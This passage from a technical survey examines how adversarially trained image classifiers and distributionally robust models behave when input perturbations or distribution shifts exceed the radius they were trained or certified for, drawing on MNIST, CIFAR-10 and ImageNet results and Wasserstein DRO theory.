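| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 17.9 |

The middle column is the best estimate of the loss due to robustness itself, although it is based on only 10 models for CIFAR-100 and 9 for CIFAR-10 with the Euclidean radius. The last column also includes the effects of differences in architecture and training data. The comparison mixes results from many papers with different training methods, so it is less controlled than Hou and Liu's experiment, but both show a substantial loss at the conventional radii.

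### Can more data or better models remove the cost?

At these radii, the classes in standard image sets do not overlap. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) found that the closest images from different classes are three to seven times the usual attack radius apart. On MNIST, the usual radius is 0.1 and the closest training images of different digits are 0.737 apart. A classifier can therefore be right on every image in the set and on everything within the radius around it. Training may not find such a classifier, and it may not do well on new images. But its existence suggests that much of the measured loss of accuracy comes from limited data and imperfect training, rather than from an unavoidable conflict between accuracy and robustness.

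Progress on CIFAR-10 supports this view. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports that accuracy under attack at 8/255 rose from 44% in early work by Madry and colleagues to 71% by 2023. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% with larger networks and 300 million synthetic images. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's collection is 75.3% accurate under attack and 93.6% accurate on unaltered images. Both figures are far above those of the ResNet-18 trained for the same radius, even though the more robust model faced a stronger set of attacks. It still trails the best ordinary model by 5.9 points on unaltered images.

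Better training methods can also improve both accuracies at once, though sometimes only slightly. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, *Generalist++* (2025) raised accuracy on unaltered images from 64.0% to 65.5% and accuracy under attack by 0.9 points.

Scale alone gives diminishing returns. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more computing power improves adversarial training less than ordinary training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that making a model ten times larger lowers the success rate of attacks by about 13 percentage points. That figure is an average over random noise, masks and image corruptions, so it does not measure the worst case within a radius.

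Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to the results of many training runs and predicted that accuracy under attack at 8/255 would level off near 90%. With 2024 methods, reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors of the time. In a small test, people also classified only about 90% of the attacked images correctly. In the other 10%, the attack had changed the image so much that the original label no longer fitted.

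This is compatible with the large distances between classes in the data, because an image can stop looking like a horse long before it matches a picture of something else in the dataset. So for some images, the conventional radius is already too large to assume that the label stays the same, and a classifier that kept the original label everywhere within it would disagree with people.

Hou and Liu try to avoid choosing a single training radius. Their network takes the expected attack size as an extra input and adjusts its calculations to match. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 reached 93.9% on unaltered images with this input set to zero, and 45.2% under attack at 8/255 with the input set to that size. Both figures are close to or better than those of separately trained networks. Results were less consistent in other tests. With a larger network on Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy under attack at 8/255 was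 21.8%, compared with 39.6% for a network trained only for that radius. Someone must also still choose the expected attack size when the network is deployed.

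## What does theory say happens once the shift exceeds the radius?

Suppose a classifier sorts points on a line by their sign. All the training points lie at −1, labeled "no", or at 1, labeled "yes", so each is at distance 1 from the decision boundary. The designer has a certificate that the error rate stays at 0% as long as no input moves by more than 0.9. In deployment, every point moves by 2.

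The classifier still gets every point right if the points move outward to −3 and 3, but it gets every point wrong if they move across the boundary and keep their labels. Both shifts are the same size in Wasserstein distance of every order, so size alone does not determine what happens beyond the radius.

"The guarantee fails beyond the radius" can therefore mean quite different things:

- **The guarantee is silent.** It covers shifts up to 0.9, and this one has size 2, so nothing follows about the error rate.
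- **An extended guarantee is vacuous.** Some certificates come as a formula that holds for every shift size. For this classifier, the best such bound at size 2 is an error rate of 100%, which is true and useless.
- **The model performs badly.** Its actual loss on the deployment distribution is high.

Under the outward shift, the original guarantee does not apply and the extended guarantee is vacuous, yet the model makes no errors. The smoothing certificate of Kumar and colleagues can likewise fall to 0% while the model's accuracy stays the same. A model can also perform badly inside the radius if the guaranteed bound is weak.

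### Gradual growth under an average cap

Theory has more to offer on the worst case than on the actual loss. As the derivation of the dual showed, the worst-case loss $V(r)$ of a fixed model over an order-1 ball is concave in the radius, so its graph never bends upward. Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove this with almost no assumptions. The loss can be jagged, and the transport cost can be nearly any function. Beyond the chosen radius, the worst case therefore grows at most linearly:

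$$V(s)\le V(r)+g\,(s-r)\qquad\text{for } s>r.$$

Here $g$ is the dual formula's penalty per unit of movement at radius $r$. For the earlier classifier with four training examples, $g$ was 2.5 at a radius of 0.1, so a shift that exceeds this radius by 0.01 can add at most 2.5 percentage points to the worst-case error rate.

A cruder bound needs only the training loss and the worst-case loss at one radius. Because the worst-case loss is concave in the radius, its rise above the training loss grows at most in proportion to the radius. If a model's error rate is 2% on the training data and at most 5% within radius 0.1, it is at most 8% within 0.2 and at most 17% within 0.5. Zhang and colleagues also use concavity to show that if the worst-case loss is finite at some positive radius, it is finite at every radius.

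The worst-case loss can jump only at radius zero. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a loss that is 0 if the input is exactly 0 and 1 otherwise, with all the training data at 0. The worst-case loss is 0 without a shift and 1 at any positive radius, because even a tiny shift can move every point away from 0. This jump cannot happen if the loss has a finite Lipschitz constant.

Past the critical radius described by Azizian and colleagues, a larger shift cannot raise the worst-case loss any further.

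For balls of higher order $p$, the budget in the formula is $r^p$, so doubling the radius can multiply the rise in worst-case loss by up to $2^p$, which is 4 at order 2 and 1,024 at order 10. For example, if all the training data lie at 0 and the loss is $x^2$, the worst-case loss over an order-2 ball is $r^2$, which quadruples when the radius doubles.

### A jump under a pointwise cap

At order infinity there is no such limit. In the example where every point is at distance 1 from the boundary, an adversary has to move a point slightly more than 1 to cause an error. At any finite order $p$, moving a fraction $q$ of the points this far uses about $q$ of the budget $r^p$, so the worst-case error rate for a radius $r$ below 1 is $r^p$.

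| Radius | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 10 | Order infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 81% | 35% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 98% | 90% | 0% |
| 1.01 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With an average cap of 0.9, the worst-case error rate is already 90%, so raising the cap past 1 adds only ten percentage points. With a pointwise cap, the worst-case error rate is 0% for any cap below 1 and 100% for any cap above it. At exactly 1, the rate depends on whether a point on the boundary counts as an error. Zhang and colleagues note that whether shifts equal to the cap are allowed can matter under a pointwise cap but makes no difference under an average cap.

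The argument for concavity fails under a pointwise cap because it relies on mixing transport plans. If one plan moves every point by 0.5 and another moves every point by 1.5, applying each to half of the data gives an average move of 1, which an average cap of 1 allows. But the longest move is still 1.5, so a pointwise cap of 1 forbids the mixture.

The worst-case loss can become infinite at a finite pointwise radius. Suppose the training data lie at 0 and the loss is $1/(1-z)$ for inputs $z$ below 1. The worst-case loss is 10 at a radius of 0.9 and 100 at 0.99, and it grows without limit as the radius approaches 1. If the radius instead capped the average distance moved, the worst-case loss would be infinite at every positive radius, so the designer would have noticed the problem immediately.

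However, the error rate need not jump once the shift exceeds the radius. Under a pointwise cap of $\varepsilon$, the worst-case error rate is the share of examples that lie within $\varepsilon$ of an error. As the cap grows, this rate rises gradually if the distances vary a lot and abruptly if many examples lie at nearly the same distance. If the training loss counts only errors within the chosen radius, moving an example further than that from the boundary does not lower the loss, so many examples may end up just outside the radius.

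A better classifier cannot always remove the jump in error. *Robust Classification Under $\ell_0$ Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (2021) examines an adversary who may change $k$ of an input's $d$ features by any amount, with $k=d^\alpha$. In some settings with very many features, the best possible classifier is as accurate as it would be without an attack while $\alpha$ is below a threshold, and no better than chance above it. If the threshold were 0.5, accuracy on inputs with 10,000 features would collapse at around 100 changed features. In other settings, the lowest possible error rate rises continuously, but the classifier must discard many informative features to achieve it, which makes it less accurate on unaltered data.

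### Why the gradual curve is the more pessimistic one

The columns of the table describe the same classifier, so the gradual rise at order 1 does not mean the model has become more robust. The average cap is more demanding because, as Sinha and colleagues note, the worst case under a pointwise cap is never higher than under an average cap of the same size.

Zhang and colleagues derive the largest radius at which the worst-case error rate stays at or below a target. This radius can be much larger under a pointwise cap than under an order-1 cap. Suppose the target is 5% and the closest 5% of examples all lie 0.4 from an error. The largest radius is then 0.02 (5% of 0.4) under an order-1 cap and 0.4 under a pointwise cap, which is twenty times as large. If the distances within this 5% vary, the ratio is even higher.

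A designer can also use this ordering to limit a pointwise jump. If a certificate for an average cap of 1.1 bounds the error rate by 30%, the pointwise curve cannot exceed 30% anywhere up to 1.1, whatever the certificate for 0.9 was.

The steepness of the loss at the training points is a less reliable guide. Bai and colleagues calculate how fast the worst-case loss rises as the radius grows from zero. At order infinity, the rate is the average steepness over the training data, and at order 2 it is the root mean square. If half of the examples have steepness 0 and half have steepness 2, the rates are 1 and about 1.41. But these rates describe only small shifts. If a loss is flat near every training point but climbs steeply at a distance of 1, both rates are zero, and an estimate based on them would miss the rise.

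### Nothing special happens at the training radius

So far the model was fixed. When the designer trains a model for a particular radius, one might expect its error rate to stay low up to that radius and then deteriorate. Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, derive an exact formula for linear classifiers, in the limit where the numbers of features and training examples grow in proportion. For two classes with normally distributed features, the error rate under a pointwise attack of size $\varepsilon$ is

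$$\Phi(b\,\varepsilon-a),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The numbers $a$ and $b$ depend on the training radius, but not on the size of the attack. The curve is smooth, and it has no kink or jump where the attack becomes larger than the training radius.

In the simplest case, the training radius does not matter. Taheri and colleagues scale the data so that each class average is at distance 1 from the midpoint between the classes. They prove that with unlimited data, training for any Euclidean radius from 0 to 1 gives the lowest possible error rate for every attack size from 0 to 1. In the previous section's example with a single measurement, the best classifier at every radius below 1 uses the measurement's sign, so a model trained for a radius of 0.1 does exactly as well under an attack of 0.5 as a model trained for 0.5.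 A guarantee for shifts up to 0.1 would not cover the attack of 0.5, even though no other classifier would do better against it.

The training radius matters when some features are easier to reverse than others, as in the previous section's example, where one feature is noisy but sturdy and the other is precise but fragile. Kumano's formula gives the best classifier for each radius in that example, and the classifier's error rate under attacks of other sizes follows directly.

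| Best classifier for radius | No attack | Attack of 0.25 | Attack of 0.5 | Attack of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3% | 50.1% | 98.7% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 11.0% | 19.9% | 32.2% | 46.9% |
| 0.5 | 13.9% | 20.8% | 29.4% | 39.4% |

Under an attack of size 0.5, the error rate of the classifier for radius 0.25 is only about three percentage points higher than that of the classifier for radius 0.5, and 66 points lower than that of the ordinary classifier. It provides most of the possible protection because both robust classifiers greatly reduce the weight of the fragile second feature. The gap between the two robust classifiers widens as the attack grows, but neither fails suddenly at its own radius.

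These results cover linear classifiers and normal distributions, where the distances of examples from the boundary vary smoothly. They show that robustness doesn't always fail suddenly at the training radius, but they don't rule out sudden failure for other models.

### A bound for one deployment distribution

The worst-case loss over a larger ball may be a poor guide to the loss on the distribution where the model is used. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, bound the loss on that distribution directly. They point out that most earlier bounds either assumed no shift or measured the worst-case loss over the ball, and that these bounds only got weaker as the radius grew. Such bounds can't explain why anyone would choose a larger radius.

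Li and colleagues assume that the data lie in a bounded region and that every candidate model has a bounded loss with Lipschitz constant at most $L$. Let $f_r$ be the model that DRO selects with an order-1 ball of radius $r$, and let $R_P^*$ and $R_Q^*$ be the lowest expected losses that any candidate achieves under $P$ and under $Q$. With high probability,

$$R_Q(f_r)-R_Q^*\ \le\ L\cdot\mathrm{dist}(Q,\text{ball})+\Lambda_r+\big(R_P^*-R_Q^*\big)+\epsilon_n.$$

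The left side is the excess loss, which is how much worse the model does in deployment than the best candidate would have done there.

The term $L\cdot\mathrm{dist}(Q,\text{ball})$ accounts for the part of the shift that the ball does not cover. The distance from $Q$ to a ball of radius $r$ around $P$ is $W_1(P,Q)-r$, or zero if $Q$ lies inside. For example, if $W_1(P,Q)=2$ and $r=0.5$, a mixture of three quarters $P$ and one quarter $Q$ is at distance 0.5 from $P$ and 1.5 from $Q$. By the triangle inequality, no distribution in the ball is closer to $Q$.

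The penalty for robustness, $\Lambda_r$, is the amount by which the worst-case loss over the ball exceeds the ordinary expected loss for the model that is best under $P$. It is zero at radius zero and grows with the radius, but never exceeds $rL$.

The difference $R_P^*-R_Q^*$ measures the gap in difficulty between the two environments. It is negative if even the best candidate does worse in deployment than in training. No training method can change it. If we bound the loss $R_Q(f_r)$ instead of the excess loss, the constant $R_P^*$ replaces this difference.

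The last term, $\epsilon_n$, is sampling error, which shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ whatever the dimension of the data. Part of it depends on how rich the class of candidate models is. The rest is about 0.03 when the loss is between 0 and 1, there are 10,000 examples, and the confidence level is 95%.

For ERM, Li and colleagues prove the same kind of bound without a ball:

$$R_Q(f_{\mathrm{ERM}})-R_Q^*\ \le\ L\cdot W_1(P,Q)+\big(R_P^*-R_Q^*\big)+\epsilon_n'.$$

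A larger radius thus shortens the distance in the bound but raises the penalty. The bounds alone do not support Li and colleagues' conclusion that DRO handles shifts better than ERM. If the penalty is at its maximum, $rL$, then for a shift beyond the radius the two terms add up to $L(W_1-r)+rL=L\,W_1$, which equals the ERM term. For a shift inside the ball, the sum is $rL$, which is larger than the ERM term.

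The DRO bound is lower than the ERM bound only if the best model under $P$ is less steep than $L$ allows, but then ERM also does better than its own bound indicates. With unlimited data, ERM selects this best model, whose loss under $Q$ is at most its worst-case loss at radius $W_1(P,Q)$. By concavity and the Lipschitz bound, that worst-case loss exceeds the one at radius $r$ by at most $L(W_1-r)$, so ERM satisfies the DRO bound too, for every $r$. DRO can still do better in practice because it may find a model with a lower worst-case loss than ERM's, an advantage the bound doesn't include.

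### An instrument that reads three instead of one

Li and colleagues illustrate the bounds with a model that has a single weight $w$ between 0 and 1. It receives a number $z$, and its loss is $|1-wz|$. We can think of $z$ as an instrument's reading of a quantity whose true value is 1, and of $wz$ as the model's estimate of that quantity. The instrument always reads 1 during training and $a$ in deployment, so the shift has size $|a-1|$.

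ERM chooses $w=1$, which has a loss of zero on the training data. For DRO, consider the worst case at a given weight. Without a shift, the loss is $1-w$, and each unit of movement can add $w$, so the worst-case loss is

$$1-w+rw=1-(1-r)\,w.$$

For any radius below 1, this is lowest at $w=1$. DRO chooses the same model as ERM, with a worst-case loss of $r$.

With $r=0.5$, the designer is guaranteed a loss of at most 0.5 for any shift up to 0.5. If the instrument reads 3 in deployment, the shift is 2 and the loss is also 2, four times the guaranteed limit. A weight of 1/3 would have given zero loss, but the training data gave no reason to choose it.

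| Deployment reading | Size of shift | Loss of ERM, and of DRO with $r=0.5$ | Lowest possible loss | Excess loss | DRO bound on excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a reading of 3, the uncovered part of the shift contributes 1.5 to the bound and the penalty contributes 0.5. The two environments are equally easy for the best candidate, so the bound is the sum, 2, which equals the excess loss. At −1, the shift is just as large, but even the best candidate, $w=0$, has a loss of 1, which lowers both the excess loss and the bound to 1. The bound for larger shifts is therefore exact in both cases, neither of which the original guarantee covers.

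If the radius is greater than 1, the worst-case loss is lowest at $w=0$. (At exactly 1, all weights tie.) The model then estimates 0 whatever the instrument reads, so its loss is always 1. This is lower than ERM's loss if the instrument reads 3, but higher if it still reads 1, or anything else between 0 and 2. A designer who correctly expected a shift of 2 and set the radius accordingly would halve the loss in deployment, from 2 to 1. But the model would be useless because its estimate doesn't depend on the reading, even though its loss guarantee would hold for a shift of any size.

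The example proves that the bound for ERM cannot be lowered to a smaller multiple of $L\cdot W_1(P,Q)$ without further assumptions about the model or the shift. At $w=1$, the loss at any reading $z$ is $|1-z|$, which is how far the reading has moved from 1. The expected loss under any deployment distribution therefore equals its order-1 distance from the training distribution. Since $L=1$, ERM reaches its bound exactly for every $Q$ in the permitted range.

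This result does not prove that DRO never helps, because the model has only one weight and can become more robust only by relying less on its single source of information. In the example with two features, a robust classifier could rely on the sturdier one instead.

### Radii that are too small or too large

Li and colleagues also simulate a seller who stocks two products with an average demand of 50 each and has room for 105 items in total. An unsold item costs 1. A missed sale costs 3 for the first product and 5 for the second. Since a full order-1 ball does not change how much a newsvendor orders, they use a smaller set of only normal distributions with a shifted average.

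With the radius set to the true size of the shift, DRO tended to have a lower loss than ERM across 500 random directions, and its advantage grew with the shift. It did not do better in every direction. The robust solution stocks more of the second product, where shortages are most expensive, and this can hurt if demand rises mainly for the first.

They then fixed the true shift at 16 and varied the radius from a third of that to four times that. When demand rose mainly for the second product, DRO could beat ERM even with a radius far below the true shift. Its guarantee did not cover the deployment distribution, but its precaution happened to suit the shift that occurred. When demand rose mainly for the first product, DRO stayed close to ERM at small radii and did increasingly worse at large ones, even though the ball then included the true shift.

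A larger simulation with ten stores gave similar results. Demand rose by a total distance of 4, and stores that ran out could order emergency supplies at 30 per item or have items sent from other stores. With a radius below 4, DRO generally had lower costs than ERM, because ERM stocked too little. With a radius above 4 and a regular price of 5 per item, DRO bought so much stock in advance that its total cost was well above ERM's. At a regular price of 20, DRO's advance orders increased less as the radius grew.

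## What happens to trained models when perturbations exceed the training radius?

The formulas for linear classifiers predict that errors rise smoothly past the training radius, but a pointwise cap also permits a sudden jump if many examples are at nearly the same distance from being misclassified. Image networks show both patterns. Accuracy can collapse just outside the radius on handwritten digits, while on small color photographs it falls steadily as perturbations grow from zero.

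### A cliff on MNIST, a slope on CIFAR-10

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban, 2020) tested networks against a 200-step projected gradient attack at several sizes, measured in the maximum norm. Its MNIST baseline, trained at a radius of 0.3 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, correctly classified 98% of unaltered test images, 91% under attacks of size 0.3, and 15% under attacks of size 0.4. Its CIFAR-10 baseline, trained at 8/255, scored 87% on unaltered images, 53% under attacks of size 8/255, 18% at 16/255, and 1% at 32/255.

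On MNIST, accuracy fell by 7 percentage points over the first 0.3 of perturbation size and by 76 over the next 0.1. On CIFAR-10, it fell by 34 points over the first eight color levels and by 35 over the next eight, so the CIFAR-10 figures show no sharp change at the training radius.

*Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) found a similar pattern in two networks that Madry and colleagues released. The best attack needed perturbations of size 0.33, slightly more than the training radius, to reduce the MNIST network's accuracy to about 50%. For the CIFAR-10 network, a size of 0.03 was enough, slightly less than 8/255.

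The contrast probably has to do with the images, since MNIST digits consist almost entirely of black and white pixels. Shaeiri and colleagues analyze an idealized version with two classes, in which every pixel is exactly black or white. The best classifier rounds each pixel to the nearer of the two and then checks which class pattern the image matches better. No attack that changes each pixel by less than 0.5 affects its accuracy. At 0.5, the attacker can turn every pixel the same gray, so no classifier does better than chance.

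A network trained on perturbations of up to 0.3 needs to learn only part of this rounding. During training, black pixels never rise above 0.3 and white pixels never fall below 0.7, so training hardly determines how the network treats the values in between, which a perturbation of 0.4 can produce.

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) found a similarly steep drop on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. A network trained with a radius of 0.1 was 73.0% accurate under attacks of that size and 8.4% accurate under attacks of size 0.2. Accuracy can fall below the 10% expected from random guessing because an attacker searches for changes that cause wrong answers.

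### Training at the larger radius

Early attempts to fix this by training at a larger radius failed. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports attempts to train the MNIST network at radii from 0.1 to 1.0, none of which succeeded above 0.3. Shaeiri and colleagues found that above a radius of about 0.35, the loss hardly fell even on the training images, and changing the architecture, optimizer, learning rate or attack settings made little difference.

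Either no network of this kind could resist such attacks, or training was failing to find one. To find out which, Shaeiri and colleagues tried a warm start. They took a network already trained at 0.3 and trained it at 0.4 for five more epochs (passes through the training data). It scored 90% under attacks of 0.4, up from 15%, and still classified 98% of the unaltered images correctly. So a good solution existed, but training from random weights had not found it. Starting from the weights of an ordinary network did not help.

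To explain this, they plotted the loss along a straight line from the initial weights to the final ones. For a small radius, the loss was roughly bowl-shaped, so a method that always steps downhill could follow it. For a large radius, the bowl shape disappeared when training began from random weights but returned when it began from the robust weights. The plot shows only one line through a space with many dimensions, so it makes the explanation plausible but doesn't prove it.

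Raising the radius by 0.01 per epoch, starting from zero, worked about as well on MNIST, with 91% at 0.4. On CIFAR-10, none of the gradual schedules that Shaeiri and colleagues tried produced a good network. The warm start helped there but had a serious drawback.

| CIFAR-10 training | Unaltered images | Attack of 8/255 | Attack of 16/255 | Attack of 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 only | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
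| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |

The network in the last row is the most robust at 32/255, yet it misclassifies two thirds of the images that nobody has altered.

A larger training radius does not always improve accuracy, even at that radius. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) trained CIFAR-10 networks at radii of 8/255 and 16/255 with four methods: standard adversarial training; TRADES, which penalizes differences between the predictions before and after an attack; AWP, which also perturbs the network's weights during training; and FAT, which stops the search for a bad input early. They measured all accuracy under attack with the same strong gradient-based attack.

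| Method | Training radius | Unaltered images | Attack of 8/255 | Attack of 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8/255 | 81.1% | 49.0% | 15.8% |
| Standard | 16/255 | 64.9% | 46.7% | 26.7% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.5% | 49.6% | 19.3% |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.3% | 35.6% | 10.1% |
| AWP | 8/255 | 80.5% | 50.1% | 19.7% |
| AWP | 16/255 | 71.6% | 40.9% | 15.9% |
| FAT | 8/255 | 84.4% | 48.4% | 15.2% |
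| FAT | 16/255 | 75.3% | 47.7% | 22.9% |

With TRADES and AWP, networks trained at a radius of 16/255 were less robust than networks trained at 8/255 at every attack size in the table, including 16/255.

Current fast methods, which save computation by using a less thorough search for the worst input, can train at 16/255 without a warm start, though not reliably. In a comparison in *SORA* (2026), N-FGSM reached 29.2% accuracy under attack at that radius and 61.2% on unaltered images, while the paper's own method reached 27.1% and 67.7%. A third method, MultiGrad, scored 36.7% under attack at 12/255, but at 16/255 it got every attacked image wrong while keeping 74.9% accuracy on unaltered images. This looks like catastrophic overfitting, in which a network becomes resistant to the quick search used in training but not to a more thorough one.

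### Is the drop gentler now?

Few papers allow a comparison across radii, because most test at only one. According to *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020), only 5 of 22 publications examined several radii in depth. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) still describes testing at a single radius of 8/255 as typical, and none of its own four test radii is larger.

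The four networks that Addepalli and colleagues trained at 8/255 declined as steadily as the 2020 baseline, losing 30 to 36 points over the first eight color levels and 30 to 33 over the next eight.

Addepalli and colleagues also propose a training method for attacks up to 16/255. Up to 12/255, it trains in the usual way. Beyond that, it alternates between two kinds of altered image. Images that still look much like the original keep the original label. For images that have started to resemble another class, the target is a blend of the network's predictions for the original and for a strongly altered version. A large network trained this way scored 85.3% on unaltered images, 58.0% at 8/255 and 26.6% at 16/255, compared with 85.4%, 56.2% and 23.1% for AWP. Its accuracy under attack is slightly higher than AWP's, but still falls by more than 31 points when the attack size doubles.

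*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent evaluation. It measures how accuracy changes with perturbation size for 20 robust CIFAR-10 networks and 10 robust ImageNet networks, using 1,000 images each. The method searches for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify each image, so one search per image is enough to calculate accuracy at every size.

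The area under such a curve equals the average size of this smallest change, counting zero for images that the network gets wrong without any attack. Scionis and colleagues express it as a percentage of the area for an ideal network, which matches whichever tested network does best on each image. On CIFAR-10 under the maximum norm, an older network by Engstrom and colleagues had 62.5% of the ideal area, and the best network, by Gowal and colleagues, had 87.7%. An attacker therefore needs changes about 40% larger on average to fool the best network than to fool the older one.

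The best networks start with higher accuracy and withstand larger perturbations than older ones, but there is no evidence in these results that the decline in accuracy has become gradual. The 2026 Fashion-MNIST network lost nearly all its accuracy when the attack size doubled.

Accuracy at the standard radius also only partly predicts the rest of the curve. One CIFAR-10 network had almost the same accuracy at 8/255 as Engstrom's, 51.2% against 51.5%, but an 11% larger area. The network with the largest area trailed the most accurate one by 1.2 points at 8/255. Under the maximum norm, all ten ImageNet networks moved at least two places in the ranking across the range of attack sizes. However, Scionis and colleagues observed only one pair of networks under that norm that changed places beyond the standard radius.

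### Counting the perturbations that succeed

Accuracy under attack is the share of images for which no permitted change causes an error, so a defense that eliminated 99% of the harmful changes around every image would still score 0%. Olivier and Raj (2023), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, therefore measure how hard the harmful changes are to find. For Euclidean attacks, they pick a random direction and measure how far the attacker has to turn from it to find a change of the full permitted length that causes an error. They average this angle over 100 directions per image and call the result adversarial sparsity.

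At a radius of 0.5, the average angle was 0.18 radians (about 10 degrees) for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 0.55 radians (about 32 degrees) for an adversarially trained network with the same architecture. These averages include only the images on which an attack succeeds. For maximum-norm attacks, Olivier and Raj first shift every color value up or down at random by the full amount, then count how many of the 3,072 values the attacker must be free to reverse. The average was 57 for the ordinary network and 277 for the adversarially trained one.

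The adversarially trained network keeps an advantage far beyond the training radius. At large Euclidean radii, both networks had an accuracy close to zero, but its average angle was still more than five times as large. This makes no difference against an attacker who can compute freely, since one successful change is enough, but it could matter if the attacker controls only some of the pixels or cannot choose the change precisely.

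On the same curve, the average angle generally shrinks as attacks grow, but it has a small peak at 0.5, the training radius. Olivier and Raj suggest that for some images, training removed harmful changes of exactly that length and left shorter ones in place. Their measure counts only changes as large as the attack allows, so it is especially sensitive to this effect. The smooth formulas for linear classifiers have no such peak.

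Protection can also extend past the radius against weaker attackers. A universal perturbation is a weaker attack because the attacker adds the same pattern to every image instead of tailoring one to each. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) repaired a network using patterns of size 10/255 and tested it with patterns of 15/255. Attacks succeeded 11.5% of the time, compared with 91.3% before the repair. With patterns of 5/255, they succeeded less than 1% of the time.

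Some game-playing agents also perform comparatively well under perturbations larger than their guarantee covers. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) states that its training loss guarantees robustness only against attacks of the training radius, and leaves open whether training at a small radius could guarantee anything at a larger one. At larger radii, its agents had the best scores of the methods compared in the Atari games Pong and BankHeist, and matched a rival method in Freeway.

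### Robustness without a training ball

If a network becomes robust through a method that doesn't involve a radius, its accuracy might decline differently as perturbations grow. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained networks without showing them any perturbed images. They started from the observation that in robust networks, the change that most increases a class's score tends to look meaningful to people, such as adding features of a dog when the class is "dog". They used a diffusion model to estimate what such changes should look like and trained a classifier to match them.

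They compared the result with two adversarially trained networks of the same architecture on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Unaltered images | Euclidean 0.5 | Euclidean 1.0 | Maximum norm 8/255 | Maximum norm 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful gradients, no radius | 78.6% | 55.4% | 30.4% | 24.0% | 1.9% |
| Adversarial, Euclidean 0.5 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 18.8% | 19.6% | 0.5% |
| Adversarial, maximum norm 8/255 | 82.5% | 56.6% | 25.3% | 37.6% | 8.0% |

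When the Euclidean attack size doubled from 0.5 to 1.0, the network trained without a radius lost 25 points of accuracy and the one trained at 0.5 lost 42. The network trained without a radius was less accurate at 0 and 0.5 but clearly more accurate at 1.0. Under maximum-norm attacks, however, it was less accurate at both attack sizes than the network trained for that norm, and it lost almost all its accuracy at 16/255.

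The third network also declined more slowly than the second under Euclidean attacks, even though it had trained on a ball. A change of 8/255 in all 3,072 values has a Euclidean length of 1.74, so the third network's training had included much longer changes than the second's. Part of the second network's steep decline may therefore be due to its small training radius. Ganz and colleagues expect that adversarial training at a Euclidean radius of 1.0 would outperform their method against attacks of that size, but with much lower accuracy on unaltered images.

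### What an attack can establish

Nearly all the figures above come from attacks, so they are only upper bounds on worst-case accuracy. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains that computing worst-case accuracy exactly is intractable in general. Certificates give lower bounds, but these are often far too low, according to *RobustBench* (2020), a standard ranking of robust models.

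Shaeiri and colleagues found a case where the upper bound was obviously too high. An MNIST network they trained at 0.5 from a warm start appeared to be 80% accurate under attacks of that size, which is impossible because an attacker can turn every image into the same gray square. Accuracy fell to 30% when they gave the attack smaller steps and more of them, and to between 14% and 20% when they used the actual gradient instead of just its sign. That is still above the 10% that guessing would achieve on ten equally common digits. Training had made the network's gradients uninformative, so the original attack missed errors that were still there. The same stronger attacks had no significant effect on the network trained at 0.4, so its 90% accuracy is more credible, though still not proven.

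Even well-established attacks can overestimate a network's robustness. Under Euclidean attacks of size 3, one ImageNet network had 20.3% accuracy against AutoAttack, the combination of four attacks behind the RobustBench ranking. Scionis and colleagues assembled a larger combination that reduced this to 15.5%. Their combination also relies on gradients, so it too could overestimate the robustness of a network whose gradients are masked.

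An attack can miss errors, but every error it finds is real, so the collapse of the MNIST network to 15% is certain for the images tested. A gentle decline is less certain, because the attack might become less effective at larger perturbation sizes. The large angles that Olivier and Raj measured are also less certain, because a failed search makes harmful changes seem rarer than they are.

### When the right answer changes

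Very large attacks can also change what the image shows. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) used changes of up to 0.125 (about 32/255) on CIFAR-10. Changes this large can turn an image into a genuine example of another class, and the paper concludes that training against them would be impossible. Addepalli and colleagues consider robustness at 32/255 irrelevant in practice, because people would often label the altered image differently. Some of the errors behind the 1% and 16% in the first table may therefore be correct answers.

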